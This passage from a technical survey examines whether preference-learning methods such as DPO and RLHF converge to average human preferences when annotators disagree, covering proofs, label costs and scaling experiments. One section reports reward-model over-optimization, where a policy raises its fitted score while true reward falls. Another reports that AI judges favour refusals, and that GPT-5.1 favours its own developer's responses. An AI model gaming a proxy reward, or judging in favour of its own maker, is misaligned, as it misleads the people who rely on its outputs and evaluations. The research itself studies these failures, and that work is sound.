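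To see why this works, let $\Delta_u$ be type $u$'s true reward gap and $\bar\Delta$ the average over types. Under the Bradley-Terry model, type $u$ chooses $y_2$ with odds $e^{\Delta_u}$. The types vote independently, so

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } y_2)}{P(\text{all choose } y_1)}=\prod_u e^{\Delta_u}=e^{K\bar\Delta}.$$

Unanimous labels therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model with $K$ times the average gap, and fitting $Kh$ to them recovers the average.

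In the earlier example, type A prefers $y_1$ by 5 points and type B prefers $y_2$ by 6. They agree on only about 1 item in 109, because agreeing requires one of them to vote against a strong preference. When they agree, they choose $y_2$, the response with the higher average reward, 73% of the time.

The loss thus depends on how often people vote against strong preferences, and the Bradley-Terry model has to predict the frequency of these rare votes accurately. Suppose one type prefers $y_1$ by 10 points and two types prefer $y_2$ by 4 points each, so that $y_1$ has the higher average. If everyone clicks at random 1% of the time, the gap inferred from the votes is 5.3 instead of 10 for the first type and 3.8 instead of 4 for the other two. The two gaps of 3.8 add up to more than 5.3, so the loss converges to the wrong ranking.

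### Why no consistent loss can use the disagreements

Throwing away every disagreement looks wasteful, but Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss of this kind can avoid it. They assume that:

- the total loss is an average over items, and each item's loss depends on the prompt and responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy;
- the types are equally common, there are more than three of them, and each follows the Bradley-Terry model;
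- training converges to the policy that is optimal for the average reward, whatever the types' rewards are.

The proof has four steps.

1. Changing the rewards of other responses can change how much probability the optimal policy gives to $y_1$ and $y_2$ together, but not the average gap between them. A consistent loss can therefore depend on the policy only through $h$.
2. Let $g_o$ be the slope of the loss with respect to $h$ when the types vote in pattern $o$. At $h=\bar\Delta$, the average slope over all patterns must be zero for every combination of voting probabilities.
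3. Take a pattern $o$ with disagreement. Make every type except one almost certain to vote as in $o$, with gaps that cancel out. Only two patterns still occur, and they differ in the undecided type's vote. Their slopes must balance, which fixes the ratio between them.
4. Now leave two types undecided, with probabilities $z$ and $z'$ of choosing $y_2$. Four patterns occur, and step 3 expresses all their slopes in terms of $g_o$. The condition from step 2 becomes $g_o\,(2z-1)(2z'-1)=0$, so $g_o$ must be zero.

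A slope of zero means the item has no influence on training. Step 4 requires two undecided types and at least one decided type on each side, which is why the theorem assumes at least four types.

That restriction seems unnecessary. With two types, let $a$ and $b$ be their odds of choosing $y_2$. Up to a common factor, the condition in step 2 is

$$g_{11}\,ab+g_{10}\,a+g_{01}\,b+g_{00}=0.$$

The average gap depends only on the product $ab$. If $a$ rises and $b$ falls while $ab$ stays fixed, the four slopes don't change either, and the equation continues to hold only if $g_{10}$ and $g_{01}$ are zero. The same argument works for any larger number of types.

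### What the discarded items cost

If ten types each choose at random, the probability that all ten agree on an item is $2\times(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 512. The typical error in a share estimated from $m$ unanimous items is $0.5/\sqrt m$, so matching a method with a fixed error of 0.05 and negligible random error requires 100 unanimous items. To get them, the developer has to collect about 51,200 items, with 512,000 labels.

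This count overstates the data needed if the goal is to estimate the average score gap. The log-odds of a unanimous vote are ten times the average gap, so dividing the estimated log-odds by ten also divides the error by ten. Estimating the average gap with an error of 0.05 takes about 16 unanimous items, or 8,200 collected ones. A method that used all ten labels on every item would need 160 items, so the loss needs about 51 times as many items rather than 512 times as many.

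A factor of 51 is still expensive. For scores that are linear in 4,096 features, reducing the typical error in the gap to 0.2 would take about 2.1 million items, or 21 million labels. Using all the labels would reduce this to the 410,000 labels calculated earlier, or about 41,000 items. (Both figures assume nearly even votes.)

People agree more often when their tastes are similar. If every type chose the same response 90% of the time, 35% of items would be unanimous. But ordinary DPO would make few errors with such a population, so developers have the least need for the consistent loss when it requires the least data.

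### The test on relabelled data

Shirali and colleagues tested their loss on HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot conversations, after replacing the human labels with votes from three simulated types of annotator. One type preferred long texts, another short texts and the third medium-length texts. The researchers trained the ordinary methods on 160,800 items, each labeled by one randomly chosen type. For the consistent loss, they repeatedly drew votes from all three types until the votes agreed, then used the shared vote as the label. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B five times with each method. The table shows how often the trained models correctly ranked test pairs by average reward.

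| Model trained | Ordinary loss | Consistent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (DPO) | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |

The consistent loss did better than the ordinary loss in all five pairs of runs for both kinds of model. But the simulation sampled votes until the types agreed, so every item got a usable label. The comparison therefore leaves out the data lost when items without consensus are discarded. Three types that vote at random agree a quarter of the time, so consensus takes 12 votes per item on average. Types that want opposite lengths should agree even less often. The consistent loss thus probably used at least 1.9 million simulated votes, against 160,800 for the ordinary loss. A developer with only 160,800 votes could have all three types label 53,600 items, and the votes would be unanimous on at most about 13,400 of them.

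Developers can't copy this procedure with real annotators, who would mostly repeat their first answer. Unanimous labels are also less noisy, because they reflect three times the average gap, so some of the improvement may come from cleaner labels rather than the better limit. The experiment supports the claim that the loss has the right target, but it doesn't show how large a dataset must be for the loss to be worth using.

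### Getting more out of each annotator

The theorem covers only losses that train the policy directly. If developers know each annotator's type, they can train a separate reward model for each type, average the scores, relabel the dataset with the averages and run ordinary DPO. This method is consistent and uses every label, but it requires training and storing several models. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the data needed for personalized reward models by sharing what users have in common.

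According to *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), preferences over three or more responses make hidden types identifiable. The paper's version of DPO finds the types and trains a mixture of language models, then combines the models to limit the worst regret of any type rather than to maximize average reward.

A cheaper option is to record which labels came from the same person. Suppose a pair splits 50 to 50. If everyone is indifferent, two independent votes by the same person agree half the time. If half the population prefers each response by 2 points, they agree 79% of the time. Shirali and colleagues use this to estimate how much the reward gap varies between people, and correct the DPO loss with

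$$P(y_2\succ y_1)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_u).$$

Asking the same question twice is pointless, so they train a model on pairs of different questions and use it to predict two independent answers to the same question.

The corrected loss uses all the data but is still inconsistent, because the formula is accurate only for modest disagreement. In the example with gaps of 2 points, the true variance is 4, but the estimate would converge to 2.3. In a small simulation with three types, DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected loss favoured the responses with the highest average reward. Making the correction stronger than the theory suggests brought the policy even closer to the optimum. A developer with limited data may well do better with a method that has this smaller fixed error than with a consistent method.

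### Response times

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to recover the average preference of anonymous annotators who each make a single choice. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence moves up or down at random, with an average drift $v$ equal to the person's difference in utility between the two options. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary at $b$ or $-b$. The probability of choosing the first option is $\sigma(2bv)$, so each person follows a Bradley-Terry model. People with strong preferences tend to reach a boundary sooner, so response times provide information about preference strength that is missing from the votes alone.

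If $z_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the choice and $t_i$ is the response time, the estimate of the average drift is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,w_b(t_i),$$

where $w_b$ is a known function that gives quick choices a large weight and slow ones almost none. Echenique and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any mixture of people if $b$ is known, and consistent if $b$ has to be estimated. They extend the result to utilities that are linear in known features.

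In simulations, the error of the Bradley-Terry estimate levelled off, while the error of the response-time estimate kept shrinking. Another test used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. With samples of up to 5,000 choices, the Bradley-Terry estimate levelled off at about 6.5 degrees from the average of the participants' individual preferences. The response-time estimate got to within about 3.6 degrees and was closer at nearly every sample size. It overtook the Bradley-Terry estimate at a small sample size, but the improvement was small because the Bradley-Terry estimate, though biased, was already good.

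The assumptions are harder to meet for language models. Everyone must have the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious. The estimate of $b$ relies on the fastest responses, so a few annotators who click without reading could distort it. It also converges slowly. With the settings in the paper, the upper bound on one part of its error shrinks like $1/(\log n)^{3/2}$, so it falls by a factor of only 2.6 between 10,000 and 40 million choices. Most of the time an annotator takes to compare two long answers is also reading time. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for reading time and differences in caution, but they did not test the method on comparisons of model responses. Standard preference datasets do not include response times, though these would be easy to record.

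### Consistency from anonymous votes

El Gadarri, Aouad and Farias claim consistency without extra information. In *The Sign Estimator* (2025), they replace the logistic loss with a classification loss, which counts only whether the model predicts each vote correctly. Under what they call mild assumptions, the method ranks responses correctly by average utility, with an error bound polynomial in the sample size. In simulations with AI models of individual people, the method substantially reduced preference distortion.

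The sign estimator's consistency depends heavily on its assumptions, because a classification loss follows the majority on each pair. In the earlier example of a response that one person in ten finds offensive, the estimator would rank that response first, because it wins most comparisons. Whether the method is consistent on real data therefore depends on how often the majority preference differs from the average.

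### RLHF and DPO with a sparse reward

Two methods with the same limit can also need different amounts of data. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same optimal policy with unlimited data if the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent the optimal policy. They then construct a task where RLHF gets close to the true reward with far fewer comparisons than DPO.

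The difference arises because a simple reward can require a complicated policy. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists. The right probability for that token depends on its own reward and on the value of everything the reference policy might write after it.

In the construction, a response has two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and the reward is

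$$r(a,b)=\beta\,\theta_{\text{sparse}}\cdot\psi(a)+\beta\,\psi_1(a,b).$$

Only $k$ of the $d$ weights in $\theta_{\text{sparse}}$ differ from zero, and $\psi_1(a,b)$ is the first feature of the finished response. Shi and colleagues choose this feature so that it contains $\theta_{\text{dense}}\cdot\psi(a)$, where $\theta_{\text{dense}}$ can have $d$ nonzero weights. The reward model reads the feature off the finished response, so it only has to learn $\theta_{\text{sparse}}$. The policy has to anticipate it when choosing $a$, so its weights for the first token are $\theta_{\text{sparse}}+\theta_{\text{dense}}$. (Both models already know the weight for the second token.)

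The squared error in the score gaps is then of order $d/n$ for DPO. For the reward model, it is of order $k\log d/n$ if the method searches for the best $k$ features and $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ if it uses an $\ell_1$ penalty, which are the sparse rates from Yao and colleagues. The table shows these rates for $d=4{,}096$ and $k=50$, ignoring constants.

| Comparisons | DPO | Reward model, best $k$ features | Reward model, $\ell_1$ penalty |
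|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.042 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.041 | 0.0042 | 0.064 |
| 40 million | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.003 |

RLHF has a tenfold advantage over DPO at every dataset size if it searches for the best features, but that search is infeasible. With the $\ell_1$ penalty instead, RLHF has the better rate only up to about 40,000 comparisons. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can do no better than $d/n$, but their proof requires $n$ to be at least of order $d^2\log d$, which is about 140 million here. At that size the $\ell_1$ rate is worse than DPO's, so the theorem does not establish an advantage for any practical form of RLHF. Such an advantage probably exists, because the features in the construction are well spread out and Yao and colleagues' faster $\ell_1$ rate should therefore apply.

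The comparison is also somewhat uneven. A reward model also has an error of order $d/n$ unless a search or penalty makes it sparse, and developers do not normally train reward models to be sparse. Moreover, $\theta_{\text{dense}}$ can be computed from the features of the two-token responses, so a modified DPO that did this and estimated only $\theta_{\text{sparse}}$ from the labels would apparently reach the sparse rate too. The construction convincingly explains how DPO can make a simple reward hard to learn, but it is less convincing as a limit on what any direct method could do.

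Shi and colleagues tested the prediction with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained one set of models on labels for the better response and another on labels for the safer one, with three runs each. In both cases, the reward model learned the preferences better than DPO when data were scarce. The training included no sparsity penalty, so the result fits the general account but does not test the rates. Larger datasets would be needed to see whether the gap closes, as it should if both methods have the same limit.

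In practice, RLHF and DPO may not have the same limit as the data grow. In separate experiments with the same model, Shi and colleagues compared RLHF with a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. RLHF did better when it had a perfect reward model and the policy could train only half of its layers. DPO did better when the policy could train fully and the reward model could train only its last layers. If the reward model is too weak to represent what people prefer, RLHF may therefore do better on a small dataset but fall behind DPO as the data grow.

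## What is measured as preference datasets grow

Consistency concerns what happens as a dataset grows, so the obvious way to check it is to vary the number of comparisons and hold everything else fixed. Most of these experiments train reward models and measure how well they predict held-out labels. More comparisons usually improve these predictions, but the point where they stop helping depends heavily on the test set. Few of the experiments can show whether a model is approaching the right target.

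### Accuracy on human labels

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives an early formula for the accuracy of a reward model with $P$ parameters trained on $D$ comparisons about helpfulness:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}.$$

If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds one percentage point, and making the model ten times as large adds 1.6. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites a similar figure for summaries, 1.1 points per doubling of the data, up to 65,000 comparisons.

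The formula must fail at some point because its logarithm grows without limit and eventually takes the result past 100%. With $10^{11}$ parameters, it gives 75% at about 590,000 comparisons and 81% at 40 million. The data behind the formula don't show where it starts to fail.

The bend falls in very different places in other studies. The reward models for *Llama 2* (2023) were still improving when the developers had used all their comparisons. The judge model in *CDRRM* (2026), which reads a rubric before each decision, improved between 1,000 and 3,000 training samples and then stayed flat up to 20,000. Learning to apply a rubric probably takes few examples, so the early plateau is weak evidence that 3,000 samples capture what people want. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, the shape of the curve depended on the dataset, and more data sometimes lowered scores on RewardBench, a general test of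 reward models.

### Experiments with a known reward

Human labels don't reveal the true reward, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its labels. Then they optimized responses against each small model and scored the results with the large one.

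One way to optimize is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest fitted score. The true reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_{\text{o}}d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{o}}$ depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta_{\text{o}}$ and then falls, even as the fitted score keeps rising. This is over-optimization.

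Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, more data raised the true reward and reduced over-optimization, but they found no simple formula for the effect. Using four times as much data helped substantially, whereas making four passes over the same data was no better than making one.

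Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000. They tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-$n$ sampling reached.

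For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the peak reward closely followed $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for $M$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ curves fit almost equally well but diverge outside the tested range. Going from 300,000 to 40 million comparisons would add 62% of the gain seen between 600 and 300,000 under $\sqrt{\log M}$, and 79% under $\log M$. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger models when the labels had no noise.

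The theory behind the curve treats every response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses, and a share $p$ of them suit a given prompt. Nothing is known about the other responses, so the best a policy can do is pick the best suitable response it has seen. The expected maximum of that many normal draws limits the gain in reward to

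$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed divergence from the reference policy. Even with $p=1$, going from 10,000 to 40 million comparisons raises the data part of this limit by only 36%.

The theory does not describe the experiment well, though. None of the test responses appeared in the training data, so if responses were unrelated, training could not have helped the reward models score them. The gains came from similarities between responses, which the theory leaves out except through $p$. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the slow growth than for the theory's explanation of it.

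The fitted curve also isn't evidence of convergence, because it rises without limit, while the reward from choosing among 8,192 responses can't exceed that of the best one.

### Fifteen million forum votes

In the largest experiment on data size, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the 15 million StackExchange pairs in a single pass. They measured the logistic loss on 12 test sets unrelated to the forums.

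On three sets with deliberately flawed responses, such as fluent answers that are off topic, the loss fell steadily with more data for every model size. On six sets with verifiable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them, the 1.5-billion model improved on none, and the 7-billion model got worse on some of the harder ones. On three sets of subjective preferences, from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators and GPT-4, more data did not reduce the loss at any model size, and sometimes the loss rose.

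Length is part of the reason. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of validation pairs where the longer answer had won, but on only 57% where the shorter one had. The second figure then rose with the logarithm of the data, so the model gradually stopped using length as a shortcut. Arena users and GPT-4 partly reward length and formatting, which made the better-trained model look worse on their labels. But adjusting for style hardly changed the results for the trained annotators, and the loss on their labels didn't fall either. Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

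A simple possibility is that the model was converging to the preferences of StackExchange voters, which differ from those of the other groups.

The test also determines where the curve flattens. Wang and colleagues used their 72-billion-parameter model to choose among 256 responses from another model. On AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, the choices were best after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers, they improved until 10 million pairs.

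### More labels, cleaner labels and larger models

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on three smaller datasets, with and without the forum training. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models predicted Chatbot Arena users' votes, adjusted for style.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B | 7B with forum data | 72B | 72B with forum data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
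| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 63.2% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Fifteen million forum pairs added 0.6 to 1.9 points, while a model ten times as large gained 1.4 to 2.0 points without them. Going from 7,000 to 100,000 fine-tuning pairs made almost no difference, probably because trained annotators labelled the smaller set carefully and GPT-4 labelled the larger one.

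Liu and colleagues tested label quality more directly on an early version of their dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the training data did not improve on the starting model, but adding checked pairs did. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a smaller test, checking by AI models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for checking by people.

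The score depended heavily on what annotators could consult. In a separate comparison, it rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer to the prompt needs, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and AI assistants. Labels made with these aids are cleaner, but a reward model trained on them learns what people prefer after checking the facts, which may differ from what they prefer at first sight.

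Part of the later, fully automatic checking kept a pair only if its existing label agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified data. Adding more pairs that pass this filter can't correct that model's mistakes, so the limit still depends on the much smaller human-verified dataset.

The choice of base model made a larger difference in this study. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same 26 million pairs, had average scores of 70.9, 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same data scored 85.8, which is 6.5 points higher than the Qwen3 model of the same size.

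Random label errors mostly increase the amount of data needed. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered the average RewardBench accuracy from 84.3% to 75.7%. Such noise turns a 60-to-40 split into 55 to 45, which keeps the same response in the majority but quadruples the number of labels that Hoeffding's inequality requires. Systematic errors can reverse the majority, and more data doesn't correct this.

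Choosing pairs well can reduce the number of labels needed. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), 2,048 pairs that each included the best of 16 responses gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary pairs. A reward model picked the best responses at no cost. Human annotators would need at least 15 comparisons to find each one, or about 31,000 in total, so ordinary pairs would be cheaper for them to label.

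### The ceiling set by disagreement

No model can predict every vote when people disagree. If a share $m$ of people prefer the more popular response in a pair, the best possible prediction matches a random person's vote with probability $m$. Two random people agree with probability $m^2+(1-m)^2$. If $A$ is the average agreement between two people over all pairs, the highest possible accuracy lies between

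$$A\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The ceiling is between 70% and 82% for $A=70\%$, and between 60% and 72% for $A=60\%$. The upper value applies if every pair has the same split, and the lower value applies if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split.

Agreement can be low even under good conditions. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), trained annotators scored responses from 1 to 5 with a detailed rubric and a reference answer. Two annotators gave the same score 52.2% of the time, and 17.1% of the time their scores differed by more than two points. (Exact agreement on five levels is harder than agreement on a pair, so these figures do not convert directly into $A$.)

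*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced most disagreements in the datasets it examined to causes such as unclear prompts and differences in taste about style. More careful annotators would not remove this kind of disagreement. The paper also found that standard Bradley-Terry reward models and AI judges fail to account for it.

The best model by Liu and colleagues matches 79.8% of the Chatbot Arena votes in one benchmark, so the ceiling on accuracy there must be about 80% or higher, unless some of the test pairs were in the model's training data. The accuracies in the table above are well below that, at 66% to 69%, so noise in the votes is unlikely to be the only reason the curves on Arena votes are flat.

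### Accuracy and convergence

A reward model at the accuracy ceiling picks the majority's choice on every test pair, but this doesn't show that a policy trained with it has converged to anyone's preferences.

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the score gaps, which greatly affects the policy. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling every gap leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the preferred response's advantage on a 60-to-40 pair from a factor of 58 to about 3,300.

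Accuracy also falls only slightly when a model misranks close pairs. If every pair splits 60 to 40, a perfect model scores 60% and a model that gets a tenth of the pairs backwards scores 58%, a difference that is hard to detect with 1,000 test pairs. In Aouad and colleagues' noisy-label simulation, 33.6% of the labels contradicted the true order. No model could have predicted more than about 66% of the labels, yet the true reward still rose with the number of comparisons.

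When people disagree, a method that converges to the wrong limit can have higher accuracy on held-out pairs than one that converges to the right limit. This can happen in the earlier example, where most people prefer a response that one person in ten finds offensive. Held-out pairs also come from the same people and the same sampling of responses as the training data, so they share any bias from how those people and responses were chosen.

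Held-out pairs contain few of the responses that a trained policy will favour, and those are the responses on which over-optimization occurs. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to over-optimization.

### What AI labels converge to

AI labels are cheap enough to collect millions of comparisons, which reduces random error. But the trained model then converges to the labelling model's preferences.

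*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) summarizes early studies in which training on AI feedback worked about as well as training on human feedback, and in which GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agree with each other. It also cites a study in which AI judges of harmfulness performed close to chance on adversarial prompts.

An AI judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other can still fall well short of the majority's choices. If two people agree 70% of the time and all pairs have the same split, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would agree with people 82% of the time. A judge at 70% picks the minority's choice on 18% of pairs, like a typical person. Different people side with the minority on different pairs, so their deviations cancel out in a large dataset, but a single AI judge tends to make the same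 choice each time it sees a given pair, so its deviations remain.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compares human votes with those of three models from late 2025 on 27,734 pairs without an objectively correct answer.

| Model | Agreement with people | Agreement with the other models | Picks the second response |
|---|---|---|---|
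| GPT-5.1 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 81.8% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5% | 82.6% | 52.1% |

These rates alone could be explained by the models making independent errors. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair and each model independently picked the majority's choice 90% of the time, the models would agree with people 70% of the time and with each other 82% of the time. Combining several models' choices would then remove most of the errors.

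The content of the disagreements suggests otherwise. All three models favoured responses that emphasize concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that emphasize flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. People were also more likely than the models to prefer answers about personal growth and resilience to answers about emotions and empathy. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were more likely than people to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, and GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Averaging the models' judgments would not remove a preference that all three share. Stronger models have come out since, but their preferences may not be any closer to people's.

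The same study found that GPT-5.1 agreed with the votes on Reddit threads about legal and academic advice only about 30% of the time, which is hard to believe. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time, and reversing all of GPT-5.1's answers would raise its agreement to about 70%. A mix-up in the labels seems at least as likely as such a strong difference in taste.

AI judges also differ from one another. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that one of the four judges it examined lacked the length bias of the other three, and warns that overall accuracy can hide such differences. The choice of judge therefore determines what a method converges to as the dataset grows.

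Even a judge that always sides with the majority changes the limit that the estimates converge to. If 60% of people prefer one response in a pair and the judge labels that pair 100 times, all 100 labels favour that response. The ranking is right, but the Bradley-Terry score gap is infinite instead of 0.405. Only regularization and the length of training then keep DPO from moving all the probability to the preferred response.

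### Combining human and AI labels

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work out the error from biased labels. For training on $N$ AI labels alone, the expected squared error in the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model, is

$$B^2+\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N},$$

where $B$ is the bias of the AI labels and $\sigma_f^2$ is their variance. More AI labels shrink only the second term.

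A developer can remove the bias by having the AI model also label the $n$ pairs that people have labelled, and correcting for the differences. But the variance then stays above $S/n$ however many AI labels there are, with

$$S=\sigma_h^2\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance from human labels and $\rho$ is the correlation between the gradients from the two kinds of label. At the start of training, when the model predicts 50% for every pair, $\rho$ is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one. At 70% agreement it is 0.4, and unlimited AI labels are worth only 19% more human labels. At 85% they are worth about twice as many. A consistent method that uses AI labels is therefore still limited mainly by its human sample.

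Frankel and colleagues propose a method that allows some bias to reduce variance. The best weight on the human correction is $B^2/(B^2+S/n)$, which approaches 1 as the number of human labels, $n$, grows. In a simulation with a known reward, 20 features, 50 human labels and 5,000 AI labels, the method nearly matched training on AI labels alone when the AI labels had little bias, and got worse gradually as that bias grew.

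They also trained reward models on a real dataset in which 5% of the pairs, about 4,000, had human labels and the rest had labels from a weaker model. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Labelling model | Agreement with human labels | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
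| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| Random scores | 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Pooling the labels helped at 74% agreement and hurt at 66%. The last column is harder to trust because random scores, which contain no information about preferences, raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. Something else about the training must have contributed.

### An experiment that would test consistency

Performance can rise with dataset size whether or not a method is consistent, because random error falls in either case. A flat curve can mean that the model has reached the ceiling, converged to the wrong target or run out of capacity. To tell these apart, an experiment needs a known target and annotators who disagree.

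Existing studies already contain the parts needed for a combined experiment. Aouad and colleagues used realistic responses, a known reward and a wide range of dataset sizes, but simulated only one annotator. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of annotator at a single dataset size. Pukdee and colleagues varied the dataset size under misspecification, but with only 16 items. Such an experiment could work as follows.

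1. Several large reward models with different tastes act as the types of annotator. The target is the policy that is optimal for their average score.
2. The prompts, the reference policy and the way of sampling pairs stay fixed. For each comparison, one type chosen at random votes with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Some pairs also get a vote from every type, for methods that need them.
3. The researchers train DPO, RLHF and a supposedly consistent method on growing parts of the same dataset, with several runs at each size.
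4. They measure the squared error in the score gaps, both on pairs like those in the data and on the trained policy's own responses, and fit $B^2+V/n$ to it.

For a consistent method, $B$ should be zero within the margin of error. A control run in which all annotators have the same taste would show how much of $B$ comes from the limits of the model rather than from disagreement.

For a linear score on 4,096 features, researchers would need around 4 million comparisons to see a fixed error of 0.2 in the score gap clearly. That is ten times the number at which the random error falls to 0.2. Simulated labels make a dataset of this size affordable.

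A simulation can't show how large $B$ is for real people, but part of that question needs surprisingly few labels. Suppose a model predicts that a share $q$ of people prefer the first response, and the true share is $p$. If two randomly chosen people vote independently, with $v_1$ and $v_2$ equal to 1 for the first response and 0 for the second, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v_1-q)(v_2-q)\big]=(p-q)^2.$$

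Averaging this product over many pairs gives the model's squared error without the noise of individual votes. Four votes on a pair give six such products, so about 6,700 pairs, or 27,000 votes, would be enough to detect a typical error of five percentage points. MultiPref is large enough, although its ties would need separate treatment and its annotators come from two groups. Repeating the measurement for models trained on more and more comparisons from the same population would show whether their predictions converge to the true vote shares. Because anonymous votes do not determine the average reward, the measurement could not show whether the models converge to that.

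## How much weight a theoretical guarantee deserves against experiments

Experiments rarely show what a method converges to, and most proven bounds are vacuous at real dataset sizes. A developer choosing a training method must therefore decide how far to trust each kind of evidence. Researchers disagree about this, and part of their disagreement predates machine learning.

### What theory is for

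Many statisticians treat consistency as a basic requirement because more data cannot correct a method that converges to the wrong answer. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, a survey of the philosophy of scientific inference, calls it a "minimum qualification" for statistical methods.

Alignment papers also use consistency arguments. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) cites a classical theorem about losses of the form $f(u)$, where $u$ is the score difference in favour of the preferred response. If $f$ is convex, has a continuous derivative and slopes downward at zero, the score difference that minimises expected loss always favours the majority's choice.

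This requirement is easy to meet. On a pair that splits 60 to 40, the logistic loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.405, the squared loss $(1-u)^2$ at 0.2 and the exponential loss $e^{-u}$ at 0.203. These values are all positive, so all three losses meet it, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them. The theorem also assumes that the model can set the score difference of each pair freely and that training finds the exact minimum.

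A proof that a method is inconsistent is more informative than a proof that it is consistent. A proof of inconsistency usually includes a population on which the method goes wrong, and a developer can calculate how many labels it takes for the error to appear. In the earlier example of a response that one person in ten finds offensive, about 400 labels were enough. A proof of consistency contains no such number, so a developer can learn hardly anything from it about a realistic dataset.

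Some learning theorists want to replace classical consistency. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) objects that classical consistency is purely asymptotic and "provides no convergence guarantee". *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) adds that it gives no information about the restricted classes of models that people actually train. Both papers prefer bounds that use a model's excess loss to limit its excess ranking error, for a given model class and at any sample size.

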